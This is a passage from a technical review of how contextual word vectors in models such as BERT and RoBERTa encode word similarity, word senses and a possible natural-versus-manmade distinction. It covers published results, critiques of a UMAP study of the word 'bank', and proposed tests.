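| BERT-base, layer 11 | 0.221 | 0.319 | 0.076 |
| BERT-base, layer 12 | 0.233 | 0.325 | 0.082 |

These values are lower than in other studies, even for GloVe, so only comparisons within the table are reliable. BERT's lower layers do better than the static vectors on similarity and worse than FastText on the other two collections. The training objective may explain this, since it tends to produce similar vectors for words that fit the same gaps, such as *wolf* and *bear*. But opposites such as *hot* and *cold* also fit many of the same gaps.

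Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) showed in *All Bark and No Bite* that the table's apparent drop in information about word meaning in BERT's upper layers is largely an effect of a few outlier dimensions. They averaged each word's vectors over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences and compared the vector similarities of 4,577 word pairs with human ratings. They then standardised every coordinate by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Unlike whitening, this leaves the correlations between coordinates in place. After standardisation, similarities from the later layers matched the human ratings at least as well as those from the middle layers. Standardising improved the match in nearly every layer of the four models they tested, including RoBERTa, but not in BERT's early layers.

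So the vectors reflect similarity, but only roughly. Even with a correlation of 0.58, they account for only about a third of the variation in how people rank the pairs.

### Senses of one word

*Bank* can mean a riverside or a financial institution. Researchers test whether contextual vectors separate such senses by using text in which people have labelled each occurrence of a word with its sense. The labels usually come from WordNet, an electronic dictionary that divides words into numbered senses. SemCor, a standard collection of text labelled in this way, covers more than 33,000 senses.

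In *Does BERT Make Any Sense?*, Wiedemann, Remus and colleagues (2019) ran sentences labelled with word senses through BERT-large and concatenated each target word's vectors from the last four layers. To label a word in a new sentence, they compared its vector with those of the same word in the labelled sentences and copied the sense of the one with the highest cosine similarity. The method needs no further training, so its score depends on which vectors lie close together.

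They compared BERT with two older networks that produce contextual vectors, ELMo and Flair. The simplest baseline always chooses a word's most common sense. The scores below are F1 out of 100, which combines the share of answers that are right with the share of all cases answered correctly. For the SemEval tests, each score comes from the better of two labelled collections.

| Test | Most common sense | Flair | ELMo | BERT | Best earlier system |
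|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senseval-2 | 54.8 | 65.3 | 67.6 | 76.1 | 66.9 |
| Senseval-3 | 59.0 | 68.8 | 70.7 | 78.6 | 73.4 |
| SemEval-2007, broad senses | 70.9 | 78.7 | 79.1 | 81.1 | 90.6 |
| SemEval-2007, fine senses | 48.4 | 51.0 | 52.6 | 59.8 | 71.4 |

BERT beat the baseline by about 20 points on the first two tests and by about 10 on the others. The first two come with their own labelled examples, about 33 per sense in Senseval-3. For the SemEval tests, Wiedemann and colleagues had to use other collections, which averaged five to seven examples per sense and contained different kinds of text. In some of its errors on these tests, BERT confused a noun with a verb. When the researchers allowed only neighbours with the right part of speech, the best scores rose to 85.3 and 63.2.

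For a given word, Coenen and colleagues took 1,000 sentences containing it from the introductions of Wikipedia articles, ran them through BERT-base and plotted the word's vectors with UMAP. The plot for *die* shows three well-separated groups with different meanings. Within one group, the points are roughly ordered by how many people die. UMAP can exaggerate the gaps between groups, and the researchers named the groups by hand, so they also ran a test with labelled senses.

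For that test, they averaged the vectors of each sense in SemCor and gave each new occurrence the sense whose average was nearest. If a word was missing from SemCor, they chose its most common sense. The method scored 71.1, compared with 70.1 for ELMo and 64.8 for always choosing the most common sense. Accuracy rose steadily from BERT's first layer to its last.

The gain over the baseline is only 6 points, compared with 20 on the Senseval tests, although both studies used BERT. The Senseval tests contain selected ambiguous words with many examples, while the later test uses ordinary running text, where the most common sense is often right and many other senses have few or no examples. The clear groups in the picture of *die* are therefore a poor guide to how well a typical word's senses separate.

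### A subspace for sense

BERT's vectors also contain information about grammar, which can hide differences in sense. Coenen and colleagues looked for a projection that would make sense clearer. Like the structural probe for syntax trees, it uses a matrix *B* that maps every vector *v* to *Bv*. They trained *B* to minimise

(average cosine between different senses) − (average cosine between occurrences of the same sense)

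for words with at least two senses in SemCor. They also stopped either average from counting once it had moved more than 0.1 from its starting value. Without this limit, the training mostly pushed groups further apart that were already separate. The researchers then repeated the nearest-average test, using matrices with different numbers of output dimensions. Random matrices of the same size served as a control. These are the percentages correct for the last layer:

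| Dimensions kept | Trained matrix | Random matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 71.3 | 70.7 |
| 512 | 71.5 | 70.5 |
| 128 | 71.2 | 69.6 |
| 64 | 70.2 | 68.0 |
| 32 | 68.0 | 64.6 |
| 16 | 65.3 | 61.0 |

The trained matrix works as well with 128 dimensions as with all 768. This alone is weak evidence for a special subspace, because a random matrix with 128 dimensions loses only about a point. Random projections roughly preserve distances, with a typical error of about 12% in the squared distance at 128 dimensions. The gap between the two columns is better evidence. It grows from half a point at 768 dimensions to more than 4 points at 16, so some directions carry more information about sense than others. But with 16 dimensions even the trained matrix barely beats the most-common-sense baseline, so a two-dimensional picture of many words at once will lose most of this information.

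The trained matrix improved the scores of earlier layers much more than the score of the last layer. Earlier layers therefore contain information about sense that ordinary distances don't show. Coenen and colleagues also compared this matrix with the one for syntax trees and found that the two seem to use roughly perpendicular directions. If so, one vector can represent a word's sense and its grammatical role without interference, but the researchers present this only as a conjecture.

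### How context-dependence changes by layer

If BERT simply chose one of a few fixed vectors for each sense, every occurrence of *bank* in the financial sense would have the same vector. Ethayarajh tested how much a word's vectors vary in practice. For a word with *n* occurrences, he computed

S = 1/(n² − n) · Σⱼ≠ₖ cos(vⱼ, vₖ) − A

where subtracting A, the layer's average cosine between random words, is meant to correct for anisotropy. A high value of S means that the word has similar vectors in all its contexts.

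In BERT-base, ELMo and GPT-2, S was lower in higher layers, which suggests that the vectors there depend more on context. Function words such as *the*, *of* and *to* had some of the lowest values, although they have few senses. So the spread of a word's vectors depends more on the variety of its contexts than on its number of senses. This is a strong reason not to treat every cluster in a picture of one word as a sense.

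The decline is less certain, because subtracting A does not fully correct for anisotropy. Suppose one constant coordinate accounts for a share *s* of every vector's squared length. In the remaining coordinates, two occurrences of the same word have a cosine of 0.6 and two random words have a cosine of 0. The full cosines are then *s* + 0.6(1 − *s*) for the same word and *s* for random words, so S, the difference between them, is 0.6(1 − *s*). If *s* rises from 0.15 to 0.5, S falls from 0.51 to 0.30, even though similarity in the remaining coordinates has not changed.

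Timkey and van Schijndel found that in their BERT sample, the average cosine between random tokens rose from 0.15 in layer 1 to 0.51 in layer 11, where a single coordinate contributed 88% of the average. When they repeated Ethayarajh's analysis without the five coordinates that contributed most, a word's vectors stayed very similar across contexts in every layer of all the models. The upper layers still respond to context, but they preserve much more of a word's identity than Ethayarajh's original figures suggested.

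Ethayarajh also reported that, on average, a single direction accounts for less than 5% of the variance in a word's contextual vectors in every layer of all three models. He took this as further evidence against the idea that each word has a small set of sense vectors. But the figure is hard to reconcile with his formula, because ELMo's input layer gives a word the same vector in every sentence, so a single direction should account for 100% there. Perhaps the calculation subtracted each word's average vector first. In that case, the 5% describes how a word's vectors scatter around their average and doesn't show that the average is a poor substitute for them.

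Similarity between different words is also hard to interpret across layers. *Lost in Context?* (2022) found that different words used in the same sense had cosines of about 0.3 to 0.7 in the bottom layers and 0.6 to 0.9 in the top layers, and attributed the rise to the models recognising the shared sense. But *Using Paraphrases to Study Properties of Contextual Embeddings* (2022) found that in BERT, different words from two paraphrases also became more similar in higher layers, whether or not they corresponded in meaning. Some of the rise is therefore probably due to general anisotropy.

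The layer that best separates senses may also differ between models. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) uses a cosine-based score and interprets lower values as greater separation between senses. In BERT, the score fell from 0.66 at the input to 0.21 in layer 11. In ELECTRA, a relative of BERT, it reached a minimum of 0.25 in layer 6, then rose to 0.54 by layer 11. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) describes a similar result for three autoregressive models. Two senses of a word were furthest apart in the middle layers and moved closer together near the end, although the models' predictions for the two senses continued to diverge. A picture of only the last layer could therefore miss separation that exists in earlier layers.

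### Topic, shades of meaning and rare senses

The topic of a sentence can affect a word's position as much as the word's sense does. In one of Wiedemann and colleagues' test sentences, guns stood all along a river bank. The nearest neighbour of "bank" in that sentence was "bank" in a sentence where a marine told someone to get down behind a grass bank. WordNet lists these as different senses, sloping land and a long ridge, so the match counted as wrong. The shared military setting probably brought the two uses together.

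Coenen and colleagues tested the influence of context with 25,096 pairs of sentences that used the same word in different senses, such as "He thereupon went to London" and "He went prone on his stomach". With each sentence on its own, the shared word's vector was closer to the average vector for the wrong sense in 2.4% of cases. Joining the two sentences with *and* raised this to 8.2%, but adding a random sentence had no such effect. A word's vector therefore takes in information from nearby words even when they belong to a different statement. The 2.4% is lower than it would be on new text, because the averages included the tested sentences.

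Other errors arise because the labels divide meaning too finely. WordNet has one sense of *watch* for looking attentively and another for following with the eyes or the mind, and Wiedemann and colleagues note that people also find such verb senses hard to tell apart. Sometimes the label itself looks wrong. BERT matched two sentences about property companies that each had a "land bank", but one was labeled as a supply or stock and the other as a financial institution. Wiedemann and colleagues attribute the error to shared vocabulary, but BERT's match looks correct because both sentences seem to refer to a stock of land.

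In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) measured agreement among three lexicographers who labelled difficult cases with WordNet's fine senses. Agreement was 0.537, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Merging similar senses raised both the experts' agreement and the accuracy of language models. The researchers also had large language models relabel SemCor. Older systems retrained on the new labels improved by several points, even on tests whose labels had not been changed. Coenen and colleagues used the original SemCor labels, so some of the apparent errors in their test may come from the labels too.

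However, meaning isn't completely continuous in BERT's space. *Putting Words in BERT's Mouth* (2021) explored the space with pseudowords, artificial input vectors that need not match any real token. The study found regions for distinct senses and "voids" that corresponded to no intelligible sense. So some senses can have clear, separate regions, while others, such as the two senses of *watch*, overlap.

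Rare senses are the hardest to assess. Many of WordNet's senses have only one or two labelled examples, or none, and the nearest-neighbour method cannot choose a sense that has none. A low score for rare senses could mean that their vectors are mixed with those of common senses, or only that there are too few labelled neighbours. Wiedemann and colleagues suspect that the senses may be separable, but not by simple distance. Unlike simple distance, trained classifiers can learn which parts of the vector matter.

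Finding rare senses is even harder without labels. *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved* (Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch, 2026) tested methods that automatically divide a word's occurrences into senses, including clustering of contextual vectors. The test data kept SemCor's natural mix of common and rare senses. No method that worked without labelled data or a dictionary did better than putting all of a word's occurrences into one group.

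Their scoring method helps explain why. For each occurrence, it measures what share of its group has the same sense (precision) and what share of all occurrences with that sense are in its group (recall). It then averages each measure over all occurrences and combines the two averages into an F score. Suppose a word occurs 90 times in one sense and 10 times in another. Putting everything into one group gives a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 1, for a score of about 0.90. A method that isolates the rare sense but splits the common one into two equal groups, perhaps by topic, has a precision of 1 but a recall of only 0.55, for a score of about 0.71. Splitting a common sense by topic can therefore lower the score more than isolating a rare sense raises it.

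Tests of newer masked models mostly measure what the models can learn from labels. *Pretraining and Benchmarking Modern Encoders for Latvian* (2026) introduces a test with 5,459 senses of 1,821 Latvian words, in which models train to match a sentence with the right dictionary definition. The test words differ from the training words, so a model can't succeed by memorising their senses. But the training changes the model, so a good score wouldn't show that its vectors already separated the senses. A 2025 study of Spanish nouns, described in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation*, addresses the question more directly. It compares distances between unaltered BERT-type vectors, layer by layer, with people's graded judgements of how related two uses of a word are. Such judgements suit shades of meaning better than a fixed list of senses.

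## Do the vectors separate natural things from manmade ones?

In a map of the word *bank* in RoBERTa-large, Zimmerman and colleagues found that phrases such as "bank of computers" were separated from phrases such as "bank of clouds", which they described as a split between manmade and natural objects. But *bank* means a row in the first phrase and a mass in the second, so the split could also reflect this difference in meaning. The study doesn't separate these explanations, and examples built on the single phrase "bank of" are limited evidence for how the model represents natural and manmade things in general.

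### How the study mapped a word

The text came from about 7,000 works of fiction in English, mostly science fiction and fantasy. The files were in e-reader formats and fairly messy, and the researchers cleaned them only lightly. For each of 18 words, including *bank*, *run*, *hot*, *David*, *of* and *the*, they found every occurrence with at least 100 tokens of text on each side and ran these passages through the model. They looked most closely at *bank*, which had 62,463 occurrences. They counted only tokens that began with a space, so the map of *bank* leaves out *embankment*.

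RoBERTa-large produces 25 vectors for each occurrence of a word, one at the input and one after each of its 24 layers. Coenen and colleagues had mapped one layer at a time. Zimmerman and colleagues combined all 25 vectors because they didn't know what each layer contributed. This gave 25 × 1,024 = 25,600 numbers per occurrence, or about 1.6 billion for *bank*. They used PCA to reduce these to 50 components, which held more than 99% of the variance, and then UMAP to draw the map. They read sample sentences from different parts of the map and labelled the clusters.

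The discarded 1% of the variance could still contain distinctions of meaning, because a few outlier dimensions could account for most of the other 99%.

The word always follows 100 other tokens. Because its position is the same each time, any differences between the dots must come from the surrounding text.

The paper describes the PCA step in two ways. The caption of the *bank* map refers to PCA on whole trajectories, meaning the path of each occurrence through all 25 states. The appendices refer to PCA on each layer separately. For two occurrences *x* and *y*, the squared distance between their trajectories is the sum of the squared distances in each state *l*:

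‖x − y‖² = Σₗ ‖xₗ − yₗ‖²

If PCA keeps all its components, it only shifts and rotates or reflects a layer's vectors, so every term in this sum stays the same. The two procedures would then give the same distances, provided the researchers joined the layers again before running UMAP. They discard different information, because keeping 50 components of the whole trajectory favours the layers in which the vectors vary most, while keeping 50 per layer retains some of the variation in every layer.

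Zimmerman and colleagues warn that separate PCAs may have flipped or rotated some layers relative to others. This would affect their three-dimensional drawings of the paths from layer to layer more than the distances within a layer. Either way, a dot that combines all the layers doesn't correspond to any single state of the model, and the map can't show in which layer two groups separate.

### The maps of "bank", "run" and "the"

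The map of *bank* separates the financial sense from river banks and data banks. The financial uses divide further into banks as physical places and banks as abstract institutions. A small column of clusters contains food, blood and gene banks, along with *banked* meaning *turned*. The researchers suggest that these all relate to bodies. Another area contains idioms and piggy banks.

The main groups are credible because labelled data show a similar pattern. Wiedemann and colleagues used t-SNE to plot *bank* in sentences that annotators had labelled with six senses. In BERT's vectors, some senses formed clearly separate clusters, and senses within the larger clusters mostly occupied separate regions. The same senses were scattered across the plot for Flair and only slightly separated for ELMo. The bodily group in RoBERTa's map lacks this support and depends on a connection between blood banks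 and turning vehicles or aircraft that another reader might not make.

The map of *run* contains clusters for *rung* and *runnels*, which are unrelated to running. RoBERTa's tokenizer builds its vocabulary from common strings of characters, regardless of meaning, and splits these words into *run* and one or more other pieces. Their first piece therefore starts from the same vocabulary vector as the verb, and the layers use the surrounding text to separate it from the verb. Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that the choice of tokens affects the model's internal representations as well as how it divides up its input. These clusters are the easiest to verify, because a text search can confirm which dots belong to *rung* without anyone interpreting the sentences.

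Other groups in *run* require more interpretation. One contains uses related to flowing, and another those that emphasise how an action ends, as in "run into a wall". The researchers connect such groups with human experience of space and time. A simpler explanation is that these uses occur with different words, such as names of liquids and "down" in the first group, and words for people and "into" in the second.

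Most of the groups in the map of *the* seemed to follow grammar. One contained the construction in "the more, the merrier", where two linked uses of *the* can be some distance apart. Another seemed to depend entirely on the formatting of dialogue. In another region, *the* appeared with words related to vehicles. Zimmerman and colleagues speculate that the model may have built a new aspect of meaning for *the* from its frequent use with such words.

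Through attention, the vector of *the* in "the truck" can contain information about trucks, so the vehicle region doesn't require *the* to have a new meaning. Likewise, the vector of *bank* in "bank of computers" could contain information about computers. A cluster of manmade things in the map of *bank* might therefore reflect only the nouns that follow the word, not a distinction in how the model represents *bank* itself.

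### Rows and heaps

For the phrase "bank of", Zimmerman and colleagues describe one cluster of manmade objects, such as computers, and another of natural ones, such as clouds. Within the natural cluster, solids such as rubble formed one group and gases such as mist formed another.

The comparison between computers and clouds changes two things at once. Let *M* be the effect of being manmade instead of natural, and *R* the effect of standing in a row instead of forming a mass. If the effects simply add up, then

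computers − clouds = M + R

A gap of 3 units could mean that *M* is 3 and *R* is 0, or the reverse, or anything in between. A bank of smog would separate the two effects, because smog is largely manmade but forms a mass like a cloud:

smog − clouds = M

An alien insect with a bank of eyes, as might appear in science fiction, would be the opposite case, because its eyes are natural but stand in a row.

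Dictionaries support the explanation based on sense. WordNet has one sense of *bank* for "a long ridge or pile" and another for similar objects arranged in a row or in tiers, such as a bank of switches. A bank of clouds fits the first sense, and a bank of computers fits the second. The two senses also have different histories in English. Etymologists usually trace the first to a Scandinavian word for a slope and the second to the French *banc*, a bench. English speakers also used that word for a rowers' bench and then for a row of oars. The financial *bank* came through French and Italian from a money-changer's table. All three probably go back to related Germanic words.

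The model has no access to these histories except through text about them. They matter here because they show that the difference between a row and a heap was not invented to explain the map. Lexicographers separated the two senses on other grounds, and neither definition mentions whether the objects are natural or manmade.

Rubble is some evidence for the explanation based on sense. It is often the remains of a building, so a strict division into natural and manmade would put it at least partly with the computers. But rubble forms a heap, and Zimmerman and colleagues found it in the same cluster as clouds and mist. The evidence is limited because rubble can also be broken rock from a cliff, and the paper doesn't give the sentences. Counting how many of them involve collapsed buildings would help.

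The "bank of" phrases differ for a masked model, although the researchers regard them as arguably identical for generating plausible text and so find the split striking. If training hides the word *bank* in "a bank of computers", good guesses include *row*, *rack* and *array*. In "a bank of mist", they include *wall*, *layer* and *blanket*. *Pile*, *heap* and *mound* are better guesses for rubble. Different vectors for the three phrases help the model assign probabilities to these words. These differences would produce both the split between computers and clouds and the split between solids and gases, even if the model had no general category for natural things.

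Grammatical number may also contribute to the separation. *Computers*, *switches* and *monitors* are plural, while *mist*, *fog*, *snow* and *rubble* normally have no plural. *Clouds* is an exception, so number can't explain everything, but it could explain much of the separation if most of the natural examples normally have no plural.

The clusters may also reflect the scene around the object. In science fiction, banks of computers usually stand in control rooms, and banks of cloud hang over landscapes. RoBERTa received 100 tokens on each side of *bank*, enough for a description of the room or the weather, but the people who labelled the clusters saw only 10. Zimmerman and colleagues argue that the missing text would be very unlikely to contradict the patterns they saw, though it might refine them. That may be true of a pattern such as "bank of" followed by a manmade object, but the wider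 passage could still explain why the dots lie together, and a cluster that seems to contain manmade objects might instead contain indoor scenes.

A word's vectors can also split according to small details of usage. According to *Analysis and Evaluation of Language Models for Word Sense Disambiguation* (2020), BERT's vectors for *spring* in the sense of the season lie close together, but those for the spring of a specific year form a distinct group among them. This isn't evidence of a basic division between dated and undated things, and the split in "bank of" could likewise come from a small detail of usage.

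### How strong is the evidence?

Zimmerman and colleagues call their interpretations qualitative and subjective. Some clusters were hard to interpret, and those with a clear pattern often included sentences that didn't fit it. The researchers report no blind labelling, no comparison with random groups or an untrained model, and no results from a second model. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that people readily find patterns in small sets of examples from BERT, so blind labelling is especially important here.

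A label can easily fit a small set of nouns by chance. Eight nouns can form two groups in 127 ways. Suppose a reader has ten distinctions in mind, such as natural or manmade, indoors or outdoors, and hard or soft, and accepts a label even if one noun is on the wrong side. Each distinction then fits up to nine of the 127 divisions, and the ten together fit up to 90, so most random divisions could get a plausible label. With 40 nouns, the same ten distinctions would fit fewer than one in a billion divisions. The main text names only four nouns from the "bank of" clusters, so it is hard to judge how surprising the pattern is.

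The map of *teacher* is an informal comparison for the maps of *set* and *run*, which have many meanings. *Teacher* has essentially one meaning, but its map shows three very large clusters, two of which seem to be joined by thin lines of dots. The maps of *set* and *run* show many small, well-separated groups and a few large ones. So the number of meanings seems to affect the map, but a word with one meaning can still form several clusters. Without labels for the clusters of *teacher*, we can't tell whether they reflect grammar, topic or UMAP's settings.

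In their appendix on limitations, the researchers say that UMAP will always find clusters, so it is unclear how to interpret the categories, and that two obvious clusters for a word don't show that the model treats the two categories equivalently. They also found that the map of *death* changed when they used 10,000 occurrences instead of 1,000. They still don't think these limitations would create structure that the model lacks. They are probably right about the main senses of *bank*, which annotated data also separate. The claim is harder to accept for the finer splits, which UMAP could have produced itself.

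The study is also difficult to check because one of the team's computers broke. The researchers can no longer directly access a substantial part of the data and code, although some files survive in online storage. RoBERTa-large is public, so others could repeat the experiment with different books, but they might not be able to find the same sentences in the same clusters.

A second model could change the picture considerably. Chawla, Mulay and colleagues (2021), in *A Comparative Study of Transformers on Word Sense Disambiguation*, compared nine models using vectors from the final layer. They used t-SNE to plot *bank* in each one, with sense labels that annotators had assigned beforehand. They also ran the Senseval-3 test with a nearest-neighbour method adapted from Wiedemann and colleagues. These are each model's best scores (F1 out of 100) across six settings for the number of neighbours:

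| Model | Training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | Masked | 81.0 |
| DistilBERT | Masked | 80.2 |
| ALBERT | Masked | 79.7 |
| XLNet | Predicts tokens in shuffled orders | 71.8 |
| ELECTRA | Detects replaced tokens | 71.1 |
| GPT | Autoregressive | 69.6 |
| Transformer-XL | Autoregressive | 64.0 |
| CTRL | Autoregressive | 61.8 |
| GPT-2 | Autoregressive | 61.3 |
| Most common sense | (baseline) | 59.0 |

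GPT-2's plot hardly separated the senses of *bank*, while the plots for BERT, DistilBERT and ALBERT separated them well. This suggests that the main senses in RoBERTa's map would also appear in other masked models, though RoBERTa was not in the comparison. Using the final layer may understate how well some models separate senses, since *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* found the greatest separation in ELECTRA in a middle layer.

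Chawla and colleagues attribute the poor results of GPT-2 and CTRL to their training for text generation. A more specific reason is probably that these models can't use the text after a token, so in "a bank of computers", GPT-2's vector for *bank* contains no information from the word *computers*. This makes GPT-2 a useful control for Zimmerman and colleagues' result. If its vectors for *bank* also separated banks of computers from banks of clouds, the separation would have to come from the earlier text, such as the description of a control room. If only RoBERTa's vectors did, the more likely cause would be the noun after "bank of" or the text that follows it.

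### Natural, living and animate

A contrast between natural and manmade things is easy to confuse with two others. Living things include plants as well as animals. Animate things, in the linguist's sense, are those that can act, perceive or want something, mainly people and animals. These distinctions divide nouns differently:

| Noun | Natural | Living | Animate |
|---|---|---|---|
| bear | yes | yes | yes |
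| oak | yes | yes | no |
| cloud | yes | no | no |
| computer | no | no | no |
| robot in a novel | no | no | often |

Clouds and computers are both nonliving and inanimate, so the "bank of" result does not show whether the vectors separate living things from nonliving ones or animate things from inanimate ones. In the common comparison between animals and tools, the animals are natural, living and animate, and the tools are none of these, so a clear gap between the two groups could reflect any of the three distinctions.

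English text gives more evidence for some of these distinctions than for others. Animacy affects grammar and the choice of verb. People write "the teacher who" but "the hammer that", and they use *think*, *want* and *say* mostly with animate subjects. Nouns for living things appear with *grow*, *die* and *reproduce*. Manmade things are more often objects of *build*, *repair* and *switch on*, but people also build on natural land, and both cliffs and houses can collapse. Distinguishing animate nouns should therefore help a model fill gaps the most, and grouping clouds, oaks and bears together against computers should help the least. This prediction is based on how English works and could be wrong.

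Fiction can also change how nouns are used. A robot or a talking spaceship is manmade, but in a story it may want, fear and speak. Contextual vectors from science fiction might place these nouns closer to words for people than to words for tools like hammers, though a map based on newspaper text might not.

BERT's moderate agreement with human similarity ratings doesn't show whether it has a general boundary between natural and manmade things. Nouns could form four tight groups along a line, with animals at 0, tools at 1, plants at 2 and vehicles at 3. Each noun's nearest neighbours would then be in its own group, and people would agree that the close pairs are similar. But no single cut would separate the animals and plants from the tools and vehicles. Such groups could produce good similarity scores and neat clusters even if the model had no broader division.

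Results from larger models don't settle the question either. Zimmerman and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Digutsch and Kosinski found that similarity of meaning predicted GPT-3's associations between words better than co-occurrence did. This counts against the idea that models like GPT-3 only link words that appear together. But it doesn't show that the similar words fall into two broad classes, and GPT-3 is an autoregressive model, so its training differs from that of a masked model.

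### Testing the distinction across many nouns

A better test needs categories chosen before anyone sees a map. These could come from WordNet, which sorts word senses into a hierarchy with branches for artifacts, living things and natural objects. They could also come from feature norms, which researchers collect by asking many people to list the properties of things, such as "has fur" or "is made of metal". WordNet gives firm categories, while feature norms can show that people disagree about a case. Rubble, canals and bread would be poor examples for the main test because their status is debatable, but they would be useful later for seeing where the model places borderline things.

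A trained classifier's high score is evidence that the vectors separate natural things from manmade ones only if it comes from nouns left out of the training. RoBERTa-large's vectors have 1,024 numbers each. With up to 1,025 nouns in general position, meaning that their vectors have no special alignment, a flat boundary can separate any two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. With 2,050 nouns, it can still do so for half of all possible labellings.

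A classifier can label held-out nouns correctly even if the model has no general distinction between natural and manmade things. Suppose the model separates nouns into eight kinds, such as animals, plants and tools, but has no wider categories. A classifier that learned where each kind's vectors lie would still label a new animal as natural and a new tool as manmade. It could learn an arbitrary rule, such as "animals and vehicles against plants and tools", just as well. To test for a general distinction, researchers have to hold out whole kinds of noun.

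One test would use 200 nouns, 25 from each of eight kinds. The natural kinds could be animals, plants, landforms and weather, and the manmade kinds could be tools, vehicles, buildings and electronic devices. Each natural noun would have a manmade partner with similar frequency and the same number of tokens.

1. Put every noun into the same neutral sentences, such as "They noticed the ___ and stopped." This prevents differences in scene from separating the groups.

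2. Train a simple classifier on three natural and three manmade kinds, then test it on the two kinds left out. For example, it might train without weather and vehicles, then have to label clouds and trucks. Repeat this for all 16 pairs of kinds and average the accuracy. Guessing would give 50%.

3. Repeat the whole procedure for every other way of dividing the eight kinds into two sets of four. There are 35 divisions in total. If natural against manmade were no more real to the model than the rest, it would come first only about 3% of the time.

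4. Check which distinction the boundary follows. Train on animals and plants against the four manmade kinds, then test landforms and weather. If cliffs and clouds fall on the manmade side, the classifier has probably learned a boundary between living and nonliving things. Training on animals alone and testing on plants would help to separate living from animate.

5. Run the same test on static word vectors, an untrained RoBERTa and at least one other masked model. Static vectors would show how much of the distinction is available without context.

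The sample size should be counted in nouns, or even kinds of noun, rather than sentences. Twenty sentences for each noun would give 4,000 vectors but still only 200 nouns. If the errors for different nouns were independent, the margin of error around 50% would be about 7 percentage points. Results for nouns of the same kind tend to be similar, so the true margin is larger. This is why the comparison with the other 34 divisions matters.

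The "bank of" result needs a separate test in which material and arrangement vary independently. Researchers could collect vectors for *row*, *heap*, *pile* and *array* in phrases such as "a row of boulders", "a row of monitors", "a heap of leaves" and "a heap of keyboards". They could train a classifier on these vectors to tell natural from manmade, then test it on the vector of *bank* in phrases with new nouns. Because rows and heaps would each contain both kinds of object, the classifier couldn't succeed by telling rows from heaps. Comparing its accuracy with that of a classifier using only the noun's static vector would show whether the vector of *bank* adds anything to information copied from the noun.

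Zimmerman and colleagues suggest training classifiers on the clusters in their maps and applying them to new text. For "bank of", the most informative new phrases would be those for which the two explanations predict different clusters, such as "bank of smog" and "bank of eyes". If a classifier trained on the computer and cloud clusters put the smog with the clouds and the eyes with the computers, the clusters would follow arrangement. The opposite result would support the natural–manmade reading with evidence that the current map does not provide.

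## Where does the arrangement come from?

Training a masked model lowers a penalty that depends only on the probabilities the model gives to hidden words. The penalty has no term for the distance between word vectors, so it doesn't directly reward placing *bear* near *wolf*. Their closeness is a by-product of how the model computes probabilities and of which words people write together.

### Words that fit the same gaps

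A token's score at a gap is the dot product of its output vector and the model's final vector *h* at that gap. When the hidden word in "The ___ growled at the hikers" is *bear*, training moves the output vector of *bear* towards *h*. *Wolf* would fit too, and it will be the hidden word in similar gaps elsewhere in the text. Similar surroundings give similar final vectors, so training moves the output vectors of both words in similar directions. *Hammer* is the right answer in other kinds of gap, so its output vector moves in other directions.

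Bertolotti and Cazzola (2024), in *By Tying Embeddings You Are Assuming the Distributional Hypothesis*, proved an exact version of this for a model whose probabilities are all correct. If two words *u* and *v* are equally likely in every gap, their scores must always be equal, so

⟨h, wᵤ − wᵥ⟩ = 0

for every final vector *h*. The difference between the two output vectors is then at a right angle to all the final vectors. If the final vectors span every dimension of the space, only the zero vector meets this condition, so the two output vectors are identical.

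Real synonyms usually differ in frequency. Suppose *begin* is 20 times as likely as *commence* in every gap, so its score is always log 20, or about 3, higher. The separate number in BERT's output step could account for the whole difference. If the two word vectors account for it instead, they have to differ in the direction at a right angle to the flat sheet that contains all the final vectors. All pairs of words that differ only in frequency would be separated along this same direction.

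The theorem is about output vectors, but a picture of the vocabulary shows input vectors, which represent tokens as they enter the model. Input vectors depend on how a visible word affects predictions elsewhere. In "the ___ of water is half empty", replacing *empty* with *full* hardly changes the best guesses, *glass* and *cup*. If exchanging two words never changes the predictions around them, the model can give them the same input vector without raising its penalty. Bertolotti and Cazzola also state a theorem for this case, but its limit on the distance between the two vectors is so loose that any two vectors satisfy it.

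Their experiment is better evidence. They trained a small network to fill gaps in strings of seven binary digits followed by a letter that showed whether the digits' sum was even or odd. Both 0 and 1 could be written with either of two interchangeable symbols. The two symbols for 1 were equally common, while one symbol for 0 was nine times as common as the other. When the network had separate input and output tables, the vectors within each pair converged in the input table, but only those of the equally common pair converged in the output table. When it had one shared table, the distance between the symbols for 0 stayed unstable, and the network was slightly less accurate.

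BERT and RoBERTa use one shared table for input and output, so each vocabulary vector has to serve both purposes. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) investigated which purpose shapes such a table more. They compared two versions of the autoregressive model OLMo-1B, one with a shared table and one with separate input and output tables. After fitting a linear map between the tables, they measured the average cosine between the vectors of the same token. The shared table was closer to the separate output table (0.719) than to the separate input table (0.525). The two versions also differed in their training text, but a second pair of models gave the same ordering (0.637 and 0.507).

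The output step dominates because it produces larger adjustments early in training. When Lopardo and colleagues enlarged the adjustments from the input side, the bias toward the output step shrank. The balance could differ in BERT, which makes predictions at only 15% of positions, while an autoregressive model makes one at every position. If the output step dominates in BERT too, a picture of its vocabulary mostly shows which words fit the same gaps.

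### Pairs of words and static vectors

The link between text and geometry is better understood for static word vectors, which depend only on how often pairs of words occur near each other. The usual measure is pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI(i, j) = log( Pᵢⱼ / (Pᵢ Pⱼ) )

Here Pᵢⱼ is the share of all nearby word pairs that consist of *i* and *j*, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the shares of the individual words. Suppose *ski* and *December* each have a share of one in a thousand. By chance, they would form one pair in a million. If they form four pairs in a million, their PMI is log 4, or about 1.39. A PMI of zero means two words appear together as often as expected by chance, and a negative PMI means they appear together less often than that. Dividing by the individual shares removes most of the effect of word frequency.

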